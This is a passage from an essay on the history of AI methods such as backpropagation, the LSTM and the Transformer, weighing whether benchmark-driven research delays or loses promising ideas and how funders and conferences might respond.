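Changing each weight slightly, one at a time, would give the same rates, but a network with 10,000 weights would need 10,000 extra runs. According to the 2015 survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, the backward method typically takes two to three times as much computation as a single run, however many weights there are. Nobody could train a large network without some saving of this kind.

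Several people found backpropagation independently. Control theorists had worked out the essentials by the early 1960s, for problems such as planning flight paths. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a historical survey, the first explicit version for arbitrary networks of calculations seems to have appeared in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis. He was studying how rounding errors build up in long computations, and he wrote in Finnish and didn't mention neural networks.

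Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, arrived at the idea of backpropagation around 1971 while trying to express Sigmund Freud's notion of psychic energy mathematically. Liu, in *Backstory of backpropagation*, uses interviews that the participants gave decades later to reconstruct what followed. Werbos recalled that his thesis committee first doubted the method would work and later called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Marvin Minsky declined to support it because biologists held that a neuron sends only ones and zeros, while the method needs units whose output varies smoothly. Werbos lost his funding and lived for months in a slum apartment. He got his degree in 1974 by applying the method to a political forecasting problem that ten earlier graduate students had reportedly failed to solve. The next year he lent the thesis to a specialist in pattern recognition, who later admitted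 that it had got buried on his desk.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982, after deciding to spend five years working out whether neural networks were worth pursuing. Geoffrey Hinton told him it wouldn't work. Hinton preferred his own invention, the Boltzmann machine, which was more elegant but very slow, and spent over a year trying to improve it. When he eventually asked his group for a volunteer to program backpropagation, all ten students refused, saying that real neurons don't behave that way. Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend. On the first test, the error was zero, but he was ready to drop the method before he noticed this because the network's internal weights looked wrong to him.

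Nobody developed backpropagation to win a contest, which supports the dependence argument. But Rumelhart knew what he was looking for, a way to train networks with more than one layer, so Lotfi and colleagues seem wrong to conclude that the field "could not have specified in advance what it needed". He also had a small test for it, the "exclusive or" problem, in which the network must answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that single-layer networks of the usual kind can't do this. Bernard Widrow, who had tried and failed to train two layers in the 1960s, said his group would have given its "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

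The comparison with ear bones is also loose, because Rumelhart did not find Linnainmaa's thesis and put it to a new use. Liu found almost no citations of the thesis before the 2010s. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which made backpropagation famous, lists four references, none by Linnainmaa or Werbos. Several people invented the same method, which suggests that it was within reach of anyone who wanted it enough. If so, the field did not have to preserve one rare idea for decades.

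Werbos's troubles also came before benchmarks. Professors turned him away based on their own sense of what was plausible and important, until a result on real data persuaded them. A shared test might have led them to take him seriously sooner.

### Convolutional networks and the LSTM

A convolutional network checks every position in a picture for the same small pattern, such as an edge, and combines the results in later layers. The idea came from neuroscience. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to simple patterns at particular places, and others that respond to them over a wider area. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) credits this work with inspiring the later networks. Around 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a layered network based on these findings, called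 the neocognitron.

AlexNet closely resembled Yann LeCun's 1989 version, which was trained with backpropagation at Bell Labs. LeCun's team had 9,298 handwritten digits from American mail, kept about 2,000 of them for testing, and reported an error rate of about 5%. In 1994 Bell Labs compared a range of methods on a larger set of digits, and a combination of LeCun's networks made the fewest errors. By the late 1990s banks were using such networks to read around a tenth of American cheques. The design that won ImageNet in 2012 had been winning digit tests for almost two decades. The design's origin supports the dependence argument, but its development at Bell Labs looks like ordinary benchmark-driven research.

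The LSTM is a better example of an idea that benchmark-driven research overlooked. Its inventors wanted to fix a weakness in networks that read a sequence one step at a time. During training, the error signal travels back through every step, and each step may shrink it. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, only about 0.003% is left after 100 steps, so the network can't learn that an early word matters to a late one. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in a 1991 student thesis in Munich. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a memory cell that keeps its contents by adding to them instead of repeatedly multiplying them, so the signal can survive.

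Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the LSTM, a neural network they introduced in 1997, on artificial puzzles of their own, some of which required the network to remember an input for hundreds of steps. No major benchmark of the time tested this ability. Lotfi and colleagues recount that the field turned to other methods and that the LSTM paper gathered citations slowly for a decade. LSTMs won handwriting recognition contests in 2009 and were later used in voice assistants on millions of phones.

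### Out of favour, 1995 to 2012

In the mid-1990s many researchers left neural networks for support vector machines. Lotfi and colleagues blame benchmarks, on which support vector machines looked stronger. They write that the move was sensible at the time but misleading in the long run.

The digit scores don't fit this explanation well. In LeCun and colleagues' 1998 comparison, the convolutional network LeNet-5 had a slightly lower error rate than the support vector machine, 0.95% against 1.1%. A support vector machine had the lowest error rate in 2002, at 0.56%, and a convolutional network from Microsoft beat it the next year with 0.4%. A researcher who cared only about that score had good reason to stay with convolutional networks. But support vector machines did well on the many small datasets that researchers also used, and they took much less effort to get working.

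Koch and Peterson give more reasons for the shift. Training a neural network could end in a poor solution, and people needed several attempts and much fiddling to get a decent one. Each attempt was slow on ordinary processors. Support vector machines, by contrast, came with mathematical guarantees. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes Hinton's recollection that backpropagation excited psychologists because it could learn representations of words, while the machine learning community "really lost interest".

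Taste mattered too. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026), which followed the careers of more than 5,000 machine learning researchers over 20 years, reports that before 2012 most of the field considered deep networks computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. Elegance is not something a leaderboard measures. When Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht accepted a prize in 2017 for work from 2007, they spoke fondly of the "rigor police", the reviewers who had made researchers justify their mathematics in those days. Those reviewers had good reason to dislike a method that nobody could explain.

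This is awkward for the dependence argument, because its supporters usually recommend judging research by several standards instead of one. The field did so in those years, and Koch and Peterson show that this kept a variety of methods alive. But the same standards also counted against the method that later won.

Neural networks were never completely neglected. Koch and Peterson call them a constant competitor throughout the period, and Bao and colleagues note that the leading conferences published much of the work that deep learning later built on. After AlexNet, the rewards changed quickly. Researchers who had already been successful were slower to take up the new methods. Those who stayed close to their old topics published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less impact.

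### Who paid for it

Patient funders kept this work going while it was unfashionable. A private foundation and the US Navy's research office, through a programme on personnel and training, funded the report in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) set out backpropagation. AT&T paid LeCun at Bell Labs, which it owned. A German public research grant supported the work on the LSTM.

Hinton depended heavily on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds small groups of researchers for years at a time. He has said he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004, when neural networks were at their least popular, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). Hinton directed it until 2013. These are a funder's accounts of its own foresight, and they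 omit the research it backed that came to nothing. Still, Hinton led the programme in the years just before his students built AlexNet.

This group also worked with benchmarks. In the year of DARPA's first speech contest, Plaut and Hinton (1987) were already studying what backpropagation would need to become a practical tool for speech recognition. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues drew attention back to deep networks, partly by reporting a 1.25% error rate on a version of the MNIST digit test, compared with 1.4% for support vector machines. Hinton's students later assembled the CIFAR-10 image collection and named it after the institute.

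Exploratory work and benchmarks were less separate than the dependence argument implies. Hinton's group constantly used scores to check its ideas and persuade doubters, but its funding from CIFAR and the other patrons did not depend on holding the top score.

### Methods developed against a benchmark

Researchers trying to raise scores on ImageNet and translation tests produced several of the most important methods since 2012.

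Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to speed up the training of an ImageNet network. The method takes the values that a unit produces for a small batch of pictures, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so values of 2, 4 and 6 become roughly −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network then learns how much to stretch or shift them. With batch normalisation, the network reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps, which Ioffe and Szegedy attributed to keeping the values in a steady range. In 2018 a group at MIT published evidence against this explanation, but the method was already in wide use. This fits Recht's picture of the field as a search that keeps whatever scores well, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

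Later in 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual networks. They had found that on CIFAR-10, a network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the pictures it had trained on, so memorising the training data could not be the cause. The extra layers were making the network harder to train. They changed each block of layers to calculate only a correction F(x) and add it to the block's input x, giving an output of x + F(x). A block that isn't needed can learn a correction of zero and pass its input along. With this change they trained a 152-layer network and won ImageNet. They discovered both the problem and the solution by comparing scores, which is the strongest evidence here that benchmarks can lead people to new ideas.

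Even so, the idea of adding to a layer's input instead of replacing it was not new. The LSTM's memory cell does something similar, and earlier in 2015 Schmidhuber's group had adapted the LSTM's gates to very deep networks. Liu finds a residual connection in a figure from Frank Rosenblatt's 1962 book on neural networks. But there is no sign that He's team got the idea from Rosenblatt, and enough searching can turn up an early version of almost anything.

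Attention began in machine translation. The first neural translators converted a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio had the program go back to the original words and assign a weight to each one. Before writing "chat" in a French translation of "the black cat", it can give most of the weight to "cat". They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On a standard English-to-French test their system scored 26.8. A similar network without attention scored 17.8, and an older statistical system scored 33.3.

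When attention was first tested, it scored below the best existing method, but the benchmark was still useful because it showed a large gain over the same kind of network without attention. By 2015, systems that used attention held the record for English-to-German translation. Lotfi and colleagues give the credit to a community of computational linguists who had kept their own standards for decades, but that community had also been running scored translation contests for years.

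The Transformer followed in 2017, from a team at Google that wanted to train translation systems faster by processing all the words of a sentence at once, which it thought would suit modern chips. The team then tested many versions of the design, changing one piece at a time, such as the number of attention units or the size of a layer, and scoring each version on a translation test. The final version scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, more than two points above the previous best.

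### Mixed cases

Graphics chips were developed for video games and later adopted for AI, which makes them a clear example of exaptation. But they are hardware, and nobody in AI research planned or protected their development.

Generative adversarial networks are harder to classify. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014 to produce realistic images. One network makes fake pictures, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Lotfi and colleagues note that the paper did not claim better pictures than existing methods, and that one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. They conclude that benchmarks could not easily measure its value. But the paper did report that the new method scored higher than the listed alternatives on a rough measure of how closely generated images of digits matched real ones, though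 Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the measure was unreliable. The conference also accepted the paper, so reviewers in 2014 could still recognise an interesting idea without convincing scores.

Another of Lotfi and colleagues' examples partly undercuts their argument. U-Net, a network design from 2015, marks the outlines of cells in microscope images. In 2020 researchers reused it as the core of diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise step by step. That is exaptation, but U-Net had already won a contest on cell images in 2015, so it was not a neglected idea. A method developed for one benchmark can later be valuable for something quite different.

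AlphaFold 2 shows the same thing on a larger scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the 2024 chemistry prize for its makers the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research. Lotfi and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2's design adapted attention, and conclude that solving a great problem in biology "required having had linguists in AI". Both descriptions are fair, because the protein contest supplied a clear target but for many years produced no good method for the hardest cases. Part of the method that eventually worked came from translation, a field with benchmarks of its own. That year's physics prize went to John Hopfield and Hinton for work from the 1980s that included the Boltzmann machine, which no benchmark had prompted.

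### Ten methods compared

| Method | Origin | First benchmark win | Gap in years | Part played by benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models | 1960s | 1987, DARPA speech contest | About 20 | Validated |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1994, handwritten digits | 24 | Ignored, later validated |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1994, handwritten digits | 14 | Prompted LeCun's version, validated it in 1994 and 2012 |
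| LSTM | 1997 | 2009, handwriting contests | 12 | Ignored, later validated |
| Attention | 2014 | 2015, translation | 1 | Prompted |
| Generative adversarial networks | 2014 | 2014, generated digits | 0 | Weakly validated |
| U-Net | 2015 | 2015, cell images | 0 | Prompted |
| Batch normalisation | 2015 | 2015, ImageNet | 0 | Prompted |
| Residual networks | 2015 | 2015, ImageNet | 0 | Prompted |
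| Transformer | 2017 | 2017, translation | 0 | Prompted in part |

The dates of origin are judgement calls. Dating convolutional networks from LeCun's work in 1989 shortens their gap to five years, and dating backpropagation from the 1986 paper shortens its gap to eight.

The four oldest methods took twelve years or more to win a benchmark, and the six newest took one year at most. This may be partly because the field used to rely on exploratory work and now generates its own ideas, but the table would probably show some such pattern anyway. A method from 2016 that will need twenty years to win its first benchmark can't appear in it yet, and backpropagation couldn't have won a contest in 1970, when there were hardly any to enter. The newer methods also build on the older ones. A Transformer combines attention with residual connections and is trained by backpropagation, so dating it to 2017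 counts only the last step in its development.

### How much the lineages prove

Tracing the ancestors of successful methods is a poor test of the dependence argument, because every method has ancestors and some of them will always be obscure. A fairer test would take the exploratory projects of, say, 1985, count how many led to successful methods, and do the same for projects that aimed at a benchmark score. Nobody seems to have done this for AI, and exploratory work might not do well. For over twenty years DARPA gave its favoured laboratories the kind of freedom that supporters of exploratory work want, and most of the money went to symbolic AI, which contributed little to AlexNet or the Transformer. Hinton's long effort on Boltzmann machines was also exploratory, and backpropagation overtook them.

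Researchers can reuse backpropagation forever without using it up, unlike a crop, so the image of a harvest is also misleading. AI once needed ideas from outside, but that doesn't show how many it needs now. It may have enough to last for decades, or it may already be short of them. Koch and Peterson write that there were essentially no major innovations in neural network design between 2017 and 2021. Scores kept rising in those years as companies built bigger models. This may mean that the existing ideas could still produce plenty of progress, but it may also mean that nobody was adding new ones.

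Koch and Peterson have good grounds for saying that AI sped up once it adopted benchmarks. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls ImageNet "inseparable from the deep learning revolution". But the same history doesn't support the broader conclusion that a science can do without basic research. Many of the ideas behind deep learning came from psychologists, neuroscientists, control theorists and a student working on rounding errors, none of whom was competing on an AI benchmark. AI could give up much of its own exploratory research partly because researchers in other fields were still doing such work.

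## Can selection by score lose ideas that would pay off later?

The LSTM won its first contest twelve years after it was introduced, and it survived that long because a few people kept working on it. Historians can count only the slow starters that eventually won, not those that everybody dropped. If ranking work by its current score leads researchers to abandon methods that would later have done better, the rising scores of the benchmark era don't show that loss.

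### The exaptation tax

Exaptation, the later use of an idea for a new purpose, is possible only if the idea is still available when someone needs it. Lotfi and colleagues give examples from outside AI. Engineers developed the magnetron for radar, and it was later used in microwave ovens. Bernhard Riemann developed a geometry of curved spaces in 1854 as pure mathematics, and Albert Einstein needed it for general relativity about sixty years later. Nobody could have ranked either idea beforehand by its value for these later uses.

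Lotfi and colleagues argue that judging work mainly by benchmark scores imposes an "exaptation tax" on a field, meaning that fewer ideas survive if their value is hidden, indirect, or dependent on a problem nobody has posed yet. This affects new approaches most. An established method has years of tuned settings, training recipes and supporting software behind it, and someone with a different approach has to rebuild much of that before a comparison is fair. A method that would win after five years of the same work can therefore score far worse in its first paper, when reviewers already want a competitive score.

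Their historical example is machine translation. From the early 1990s, researchers built statistical translators, which learn from large collections of translated text how likely one phrase is to translate to another. In 1997 Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco published a neural translator that worked much like the first systems of 2014. Statistical systems still dominated for almost two more decades, until the attention mechanism made neural ones competitive.

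Lotfi and colleagues claim that selection by score can delay a new approach until chips, data and training methods have improved enough to make it "one-shot competitive", able to win more or less at the first attempt. They don't claim that benchmarks prevented neural translation, since benchmarks eventually confirmed that it worked.

The delay is real, but its cause is uncertain. The translation researcher Philipp Koehn has written that the neural translators of the 1990s needed far more computation than anyone had, and that nobody trained them on enough text to get beyond toy examples. If so, more funding in 1998 would mostly have produced ten more years of toy examples. But attention, a method for handling long sentences, was not a by-product of faster chips, so a small group working through the 2000s might have found it earlier. Selection by score could have delayed progress here by at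 most the seventeen years between 1997 and 2014, and possibly by almost nothing.

### An invented example

A simple example shows when it is worthwhile to keep working on a weak method. Suppose method A scores 70, gains 2 points a year and can't get past 80. Method B scores 50 and makes no progress for five years. It then gains 10 points a year until it reaches 95, but only if someone has kept working on it.

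One field puts all its effort into A. Another keeps 10% of its effort on B, which slows A's progress to 1.8 points a year. Assume that 10% is enough to keep work on B going, and that B then improves on schedule.

| End of year | A, with all the effort | A, with 90% | B, with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 76 | 75.4 | 50 |
| 5 | 80 | 79 | 50 |
| 6 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
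| 9 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 95 |

The field that hedges is never more than one point behind. Its shortfalls at the end of each of the first five years (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0) add up to 3 points. From year 10 onwards it stays 15 points ahead.

After five years, B is 29 points behind A and has not improved. A committee that looked only at scores would have closed B down, whether it compared current scores or trends, because A was both ahead and the only one improving.

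The example is rigged because we know in advance that B will take off. Suppose instead that a hundred methods look exactly like B for five years, and 99 of them stay at 50 forever. If each needs a tenth of the field's effort and researchers want to spend no more than that, they can back only one, with a 1% chance of picking the right one. The expected gain from year 10 is 1% of 15, or 0.15 points a year. These gains don't make up for the 3 points the field gave up at the start until year 29, even if distant benefits count as much as immediate ones.

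The case for keeping methods alive is stronger if each one takes little effort. If each needs only a thousandth of the field's effort, say one doctoral student in a field of a thousand people, the same 10% covers all hundred methods, including the winner. Funders could also wait for B's jump from 50 to 60 in year 6 before spending more. Much therefore depends on how many hopeless methods look like promising ones and how much effort it takes to keep one going. Nobody seems to have measured either for AI.

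### Deceptive mazes

Lotfi and colleagues also appeal to research on search algorithms. Joel Lehman, one of the colleagues, had earlier invented an algorithm called novelty search with Kenneth Stanley. The two tested it on simulated robots that had to get through a maze in a fixed time.

A small neural network steered each robot, and a genetic algorithm bred new networks from those with the best scores. In the ordinary version, a robot scored well if it finished close to the goal. In novelty search, it scored well if it finished far from where other robots had finished, measured by the average distance to the nearest of those points, so the goal played no part in selection. Lehman and Stanley drew mazes with dead ends that ran close to the goal, so a robot could get a good ordinary score by going the wrong way. They also tried selecting networks at random.

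| Maze | Runs solved, rewarding closeness | Runs solved, rewarding novelty | Runs solved, random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately deceptive | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Highly deceptive | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Highly deceptive, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

On the highly deceptive maze, aiming for the goal worked no better than selecting at random, which shows that a sensible score can mislead a search. Novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new, almost always worked. But it nearly always failed once the outer walls were gone, because a robot could then finish somewhere new by wandering off into empty space. Research resembles the open maze in at least one way, since the number of new but worthless ideas is unlimited.

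The experiment also assumes that someone will recognise the goal when a robot reaches it. The equivalent in research is using a benchmark to check whether a goal has been met, but not to decide what to work on. Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, whereas nobody knows how often AI benchmarks are deceptive. The digit tests of the 1990s, at least, favoured convolutional networks, which later won ImageNet.

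### Agreeing too early

A community can also abandon a good idea because everyone sees the same discouraging early results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities" (2007). Scientists in the model choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses the treatment that currently looks better, observes some patients, and shares the results with certain colleagues. If the new treatment is better but does badly at first by chance, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

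Zollman found that groups reached agreement fastest when every scientist saw everyone's results. Groups in which each scientist heard from only a few others were slower but more often settled on the better treatment, because one scientist's unlucky results didn't immediately discourage everyone.

A public leaderboard resembles the fully connected group, since every result reaches everyone at once. But the errors in Zollman's model come from chance in limited samples, and a test set of 50,000 pictures produces very little random error. In AI, a good method is more likely to start badly because it is poorly tuned. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor also showed that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, when the problem is hard and there are few scientists or little data.

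*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a more complicated problem. A hundred research teams each make 20 yes-or-no choices about their methods. In the main runs, the value of each choice depends on nine of the others, so a change that helps one team may hurt another. In each round, a team can look at what its most successful contact does, try changing one choice within its own expertise, or ask an AI tool about ten of the 20 choices. The tool recommends what the best of the 100 teams currently uses for those ten. Teams adopt a change only if it improves their results, but checking it takes a round either way.

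Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of teams that had no tool. The uniform advice reduced the variety of methods by 25% on average. This did no harm, and often helped, when the choices the tool covered were largely independent of the rest and teams used it in moderation. When the two groups of choices depended heavily on each other, the advice helped little at best, and communities that relied on it heavily ended up with worse methods than those without it, because what works for the leader can be wrong for a team that does everything else differently.

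Early results could also be misleading. Teams that could change 15 of the 20 choices by themselves gained from the tool at first but often finished behind, because they had more to lose from giving up their own exploration.

This model is about AI advisers, not benchmarks, but a leaderboard also encourages people to copy the current leader. If the comparison holds, copying is safest for parts that work in almost any system, such as residual connections. It is riskier when a new design needs its own training method, data and perhaps chips before it shows any advantage. Lotfi and colleagues similarly say that small advances within one approach combine easily, while switching approaches usually requires changing many things at once.

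### Looking under the streetlight

Experiments with people suggest that accurate information can narrow a search too. Johannes Hoelzemann, Gustavo Manso, Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero reported one such experiment in "The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration" (2024). The title refers to the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that's where the light is.

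Participants in an online game searched among projects of unknown value. In some rounds, the researchers told them the true value of one project. When this project was attractive but not the best, many people settled for it. Their payoffs were as much as 17% lower than without the information, and they were 54% less likely to find the best project. The researchers also report suggestive evidence from genetics that data on moderately promising targets delayed valuable discoveries by an average of 1.6 years.

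The harm depends on the visible project being good enough to settle for but not the best. Benchmarks also differ from the game because researchers can use them to score any method, not just one. The game more closely resembles the choice of problems, since people may stop looking for a better problem without a dataset or a score once a tolerable one has both.

Koch and Peterson recount that Yann LeCun used the same joke in 2017 against critics who complained that deep learning had no theory. He replied that avoiding methods that work better, just because nobody can yet prove things about them, was like looking for lost car keys under the streetlight. Any standard for judging research, including a preference for mathematical proof, makes some work easier to see.

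### Has AI research become narrower?

If benchmarks eliminate ideas, AI research should have become less varied. The most direct test is *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), which measured how evenly AI papers in a large public archive up to August 2020 were spread across topics. A program identified the topics by grouping words that tend to occur together.

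One of their measures also accounts for how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares of papers by the distance between the topics, then adds up the results. If half the papers are on one topic and half on another at a distance of 0.8, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. With a 90–10 split, it falls to 0.072.

Variety rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, both by this measure and by a simpler one that ignores distance. Klinger and colleagues found the same rise and plateau when they repeated the analysis with a different topic program and other selections of papers, though some versions showed a decline. The main finding, that variety stopped growing, is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Variety grew in the first years of deep learning as researchers applied the technique to more subjects. A field can cover more subjects while using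 fewer methods, and this analysis doesn't separate variety in subjects from variety in methods.

Datasets give clearer evidence of concentration. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues studied dataset use in 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, between 2015 and 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. A coefficient of 0 means that researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often, and 1 means that they use only one. If researchers use one of a task's four datasets 70 times and the others 10 times each, the coefficient is 0.60 after a correction for the small number of datasets.

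That was also the median in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years. For most tasks, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks, but they used the new ones less. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation reported tests on datasets made for that purpose. Across the whole field, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

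Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is healthy. Researchers can't compare results unless they share a test, and only a few institutions can afford to collect some kinds of data, such as recordings from self-driving cars. Researchers who share a dataset can also still use different methods.

The best evidence on methods is Koch and Peterson's count of papers up to 2018, based on searches for keywords linked to five approaches to AI. The number of deep learning papers surged from 2013 while the numbers for the other four approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. For example, if deep learning papers rose from 100 to 900 a year while all other papers stayed at 400, the other approaches' share would fall from 80% to 31%.

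Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Other methods lost attention and newcomers, but they didn't disappear. The flat rate means that about as many papers on them appeared each year as before. All three studies end by 2020, so they can't show whether the spread of large language models since then has narrowed the field.

### Benchmarks, companies, or a method that worked

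Benchmarks alone can't explain the narrowing, because several families of methods flourished together for 25 years after DARPA's first speech contest. One reason was that reviewers valued more than accuracy. Koch and Peterson add that computers were too slow and data too scarce for one family to far outperform the others, until graphics chips and large datasets favoured neural networks.

Companies probably reinforced the shift. Klinger and colleagues compared equal-sized samples of papers published after 2015 and found that those involving companies covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects like advertising, recommendations and computing on graphics chips, while universities did relatively more on health and ethics. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the easy route because some improvement was guaranteed,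 whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, expected new directions only "when we've run out of steam with the current approach".

The difference between companies and universities is less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each published. On the two measures that reflect how evenly papers are spread, companies were narrower in all twelve versions of the analysis, but only three of the estimates were large relative to their uncertainty. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. This could mean companies influence leading universities, or that the most successful researchers everywhere work on the same popular topics.

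The simplest explanation is that researchers moved to deep learning because it worked. A field that finds a good method should use it, so low variety may be a sign of success. Fields can also converge without a leaderboard. Car makers did so on the petrol engine, though their example also shows that a whole industry can commit to a design whose drawbacks appear later. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers neglect an alternative technology even though society would benefit from keeping it. They neglect it because most of the benefit would go to people other than those who do the work of maintaining it.

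Language research also had leaderboards and heavy corporate involvement, but Koch and colleagues found that dataset use became concentrated more slowly there than in the field as a whole, if at all. They suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than other data. If so, some of the concentration elsewhere reflects the difficulty of making datasets more than researchers' pursuit of scores. Lotfi and colleagues accept that company priorities, computing costs and convergence on effective methods all contributed to the narrowing, and claim only that benchmarks plausibly made it worse. The evidence is consistent with that claim, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

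### Objections and replies

A sceptic can say that the exaptation tax is impossible to test, because nobody can observe a lost idea. Every example, from the LSTM to neural translation, eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues compare the problem to conservation. Biologists can't say which extinct species would have proved essential, but most people still think it wise to preserve variety when nobody knows what will matter.

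Comparing abandoned ideas to extinct species may overstate the danger. An abandoned idea usually survives in a library, and ideas can be reinvented, as backpropagation was by several people working independently. Practical skill, such as knowing how to train a difficult network, is lost more easily. Selection by score is therefore more likely to delay progress than to cause a permanent loss. A delay is also easier to test for. A funder could randomly choose which of several comparable neglected projects to support, then check years later whether those lines of work had advanced faster than the others.

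Another worry is that protection would shelter bad research from criticism. Lotfi and colleagues reply that they want research judged by several standards. Protected work would have to be rigorous, clear or original even if it didn't raise a score. Funders would support it for a limited time and track the results, accepting that some projects will fail.

A time limit on support makes its cost predictable but can cut off ideas that develop slowly. In the invented example, a five-year limit would end B's support just before it started to improve. A ten-year limit would have covered B but not the LSTM's wait for a contest win. Longer support saves more ideas that improve late but also pays for more dead ends, and better record-keeping doesn't remove that trade-off. DARPA's generous early grants, most of which went to symbolic AI, show how much long-term support can cost.

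Rich laboratories may already do enough exploring. The Transformer came from Google and AlphaFold from DeepMind, and companies with large budgets can support work that doesn't immediately top a leaderboard. Lotfi and colleagues answer that a few companies would then decide which questions anyone explores, and might neglect those whose benefits they can't capture. This is persuasive about the choice of questions but less so about methods, since companies have good reason to want better ones. Outsiders can't tell how much exploring the companies still do, because they no longer publish all of it.

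### What might be done about it

Conference reviewers usually combine originality, correctness and experimental results into one ranking. Lotfi and colleagues suggest running several rankings in parallel and accepting the best papers from each. Suppose one paper scores 9 out of 10 for originality and 3 for results, while another scores 7 on both. The second has the higher average, 7 to 6, but the first would be accepted through the originality ranking. Lotfi and colleagues would also treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of an interesting paper, not as a reason to reject it.

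Diaz-Rodriguez's *Position*, which argues for putting ideas at the centre of machine learning, proposes that instead of having to show a higher score, researchers state what their idea predicts about a model's behaviour and test that prediction. For example, the training method mixup blends pairs of pictures and their labels. If the explanation behind it is right, a network's output should change smoothly and almost in a straight line as one picture blends into another. A small group can check this on a modest network. Reviewers would ask whether the pattern appeared, and would not reject the paper mainly for lacking a record score.

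Lotfi and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, which some research funders already use. Reviewers remove weak proposals, and the funder then draws lots among those of similar quality. This helps if many reviewers take the same shortcut, such as trusting benchmark scores, and so all make the same mistake. But if the reviewers set the threshold by score, method B never enters the draw. The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues is another reason to expect only modest gains from lotteries. When the AI tool recommended the methods of a random team from the top tenth instead of the single best team, the results improved only for problems that split neatly into parts.

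Funding may need more attention than publication. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that grant panels give novel proposals lower scores, whereas journal reviewers and editors can favour novel papers. A researcher might therefore be able to publish an unusual idea but not get funding to develop it.

The best-known evidence on long-term funding comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, funds selected scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, more often pays for a defined project and reviews it sooner. In "Incentives and Creativity" (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared how the work of HHMI scientists and NIH-funded scientists changed over time. The NIH-funded scientists had all won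 prestigious prizes early in their careers, and the study gave more weight to those who resembled the HHMI group.

HHMI support increased a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. More hits and more failures would be expected if the money encouraged scientists to take risks, and changes in their research topics also suggest that it did.

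But HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, and its selectors may have spotted promise that past publications don't show. The scientists also received prestige and generous budgets, which could raise their citations without any change in how they worked. Unlike DARPA with its early grants, HHMI reviews its scientists seriously before renewing their support. The study is good evidence for giving proven scientists more time and freedom, but it is less informative about an unknown student whose method scores 50 when the leader scores 80.

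## Does past success predict success on new problems?

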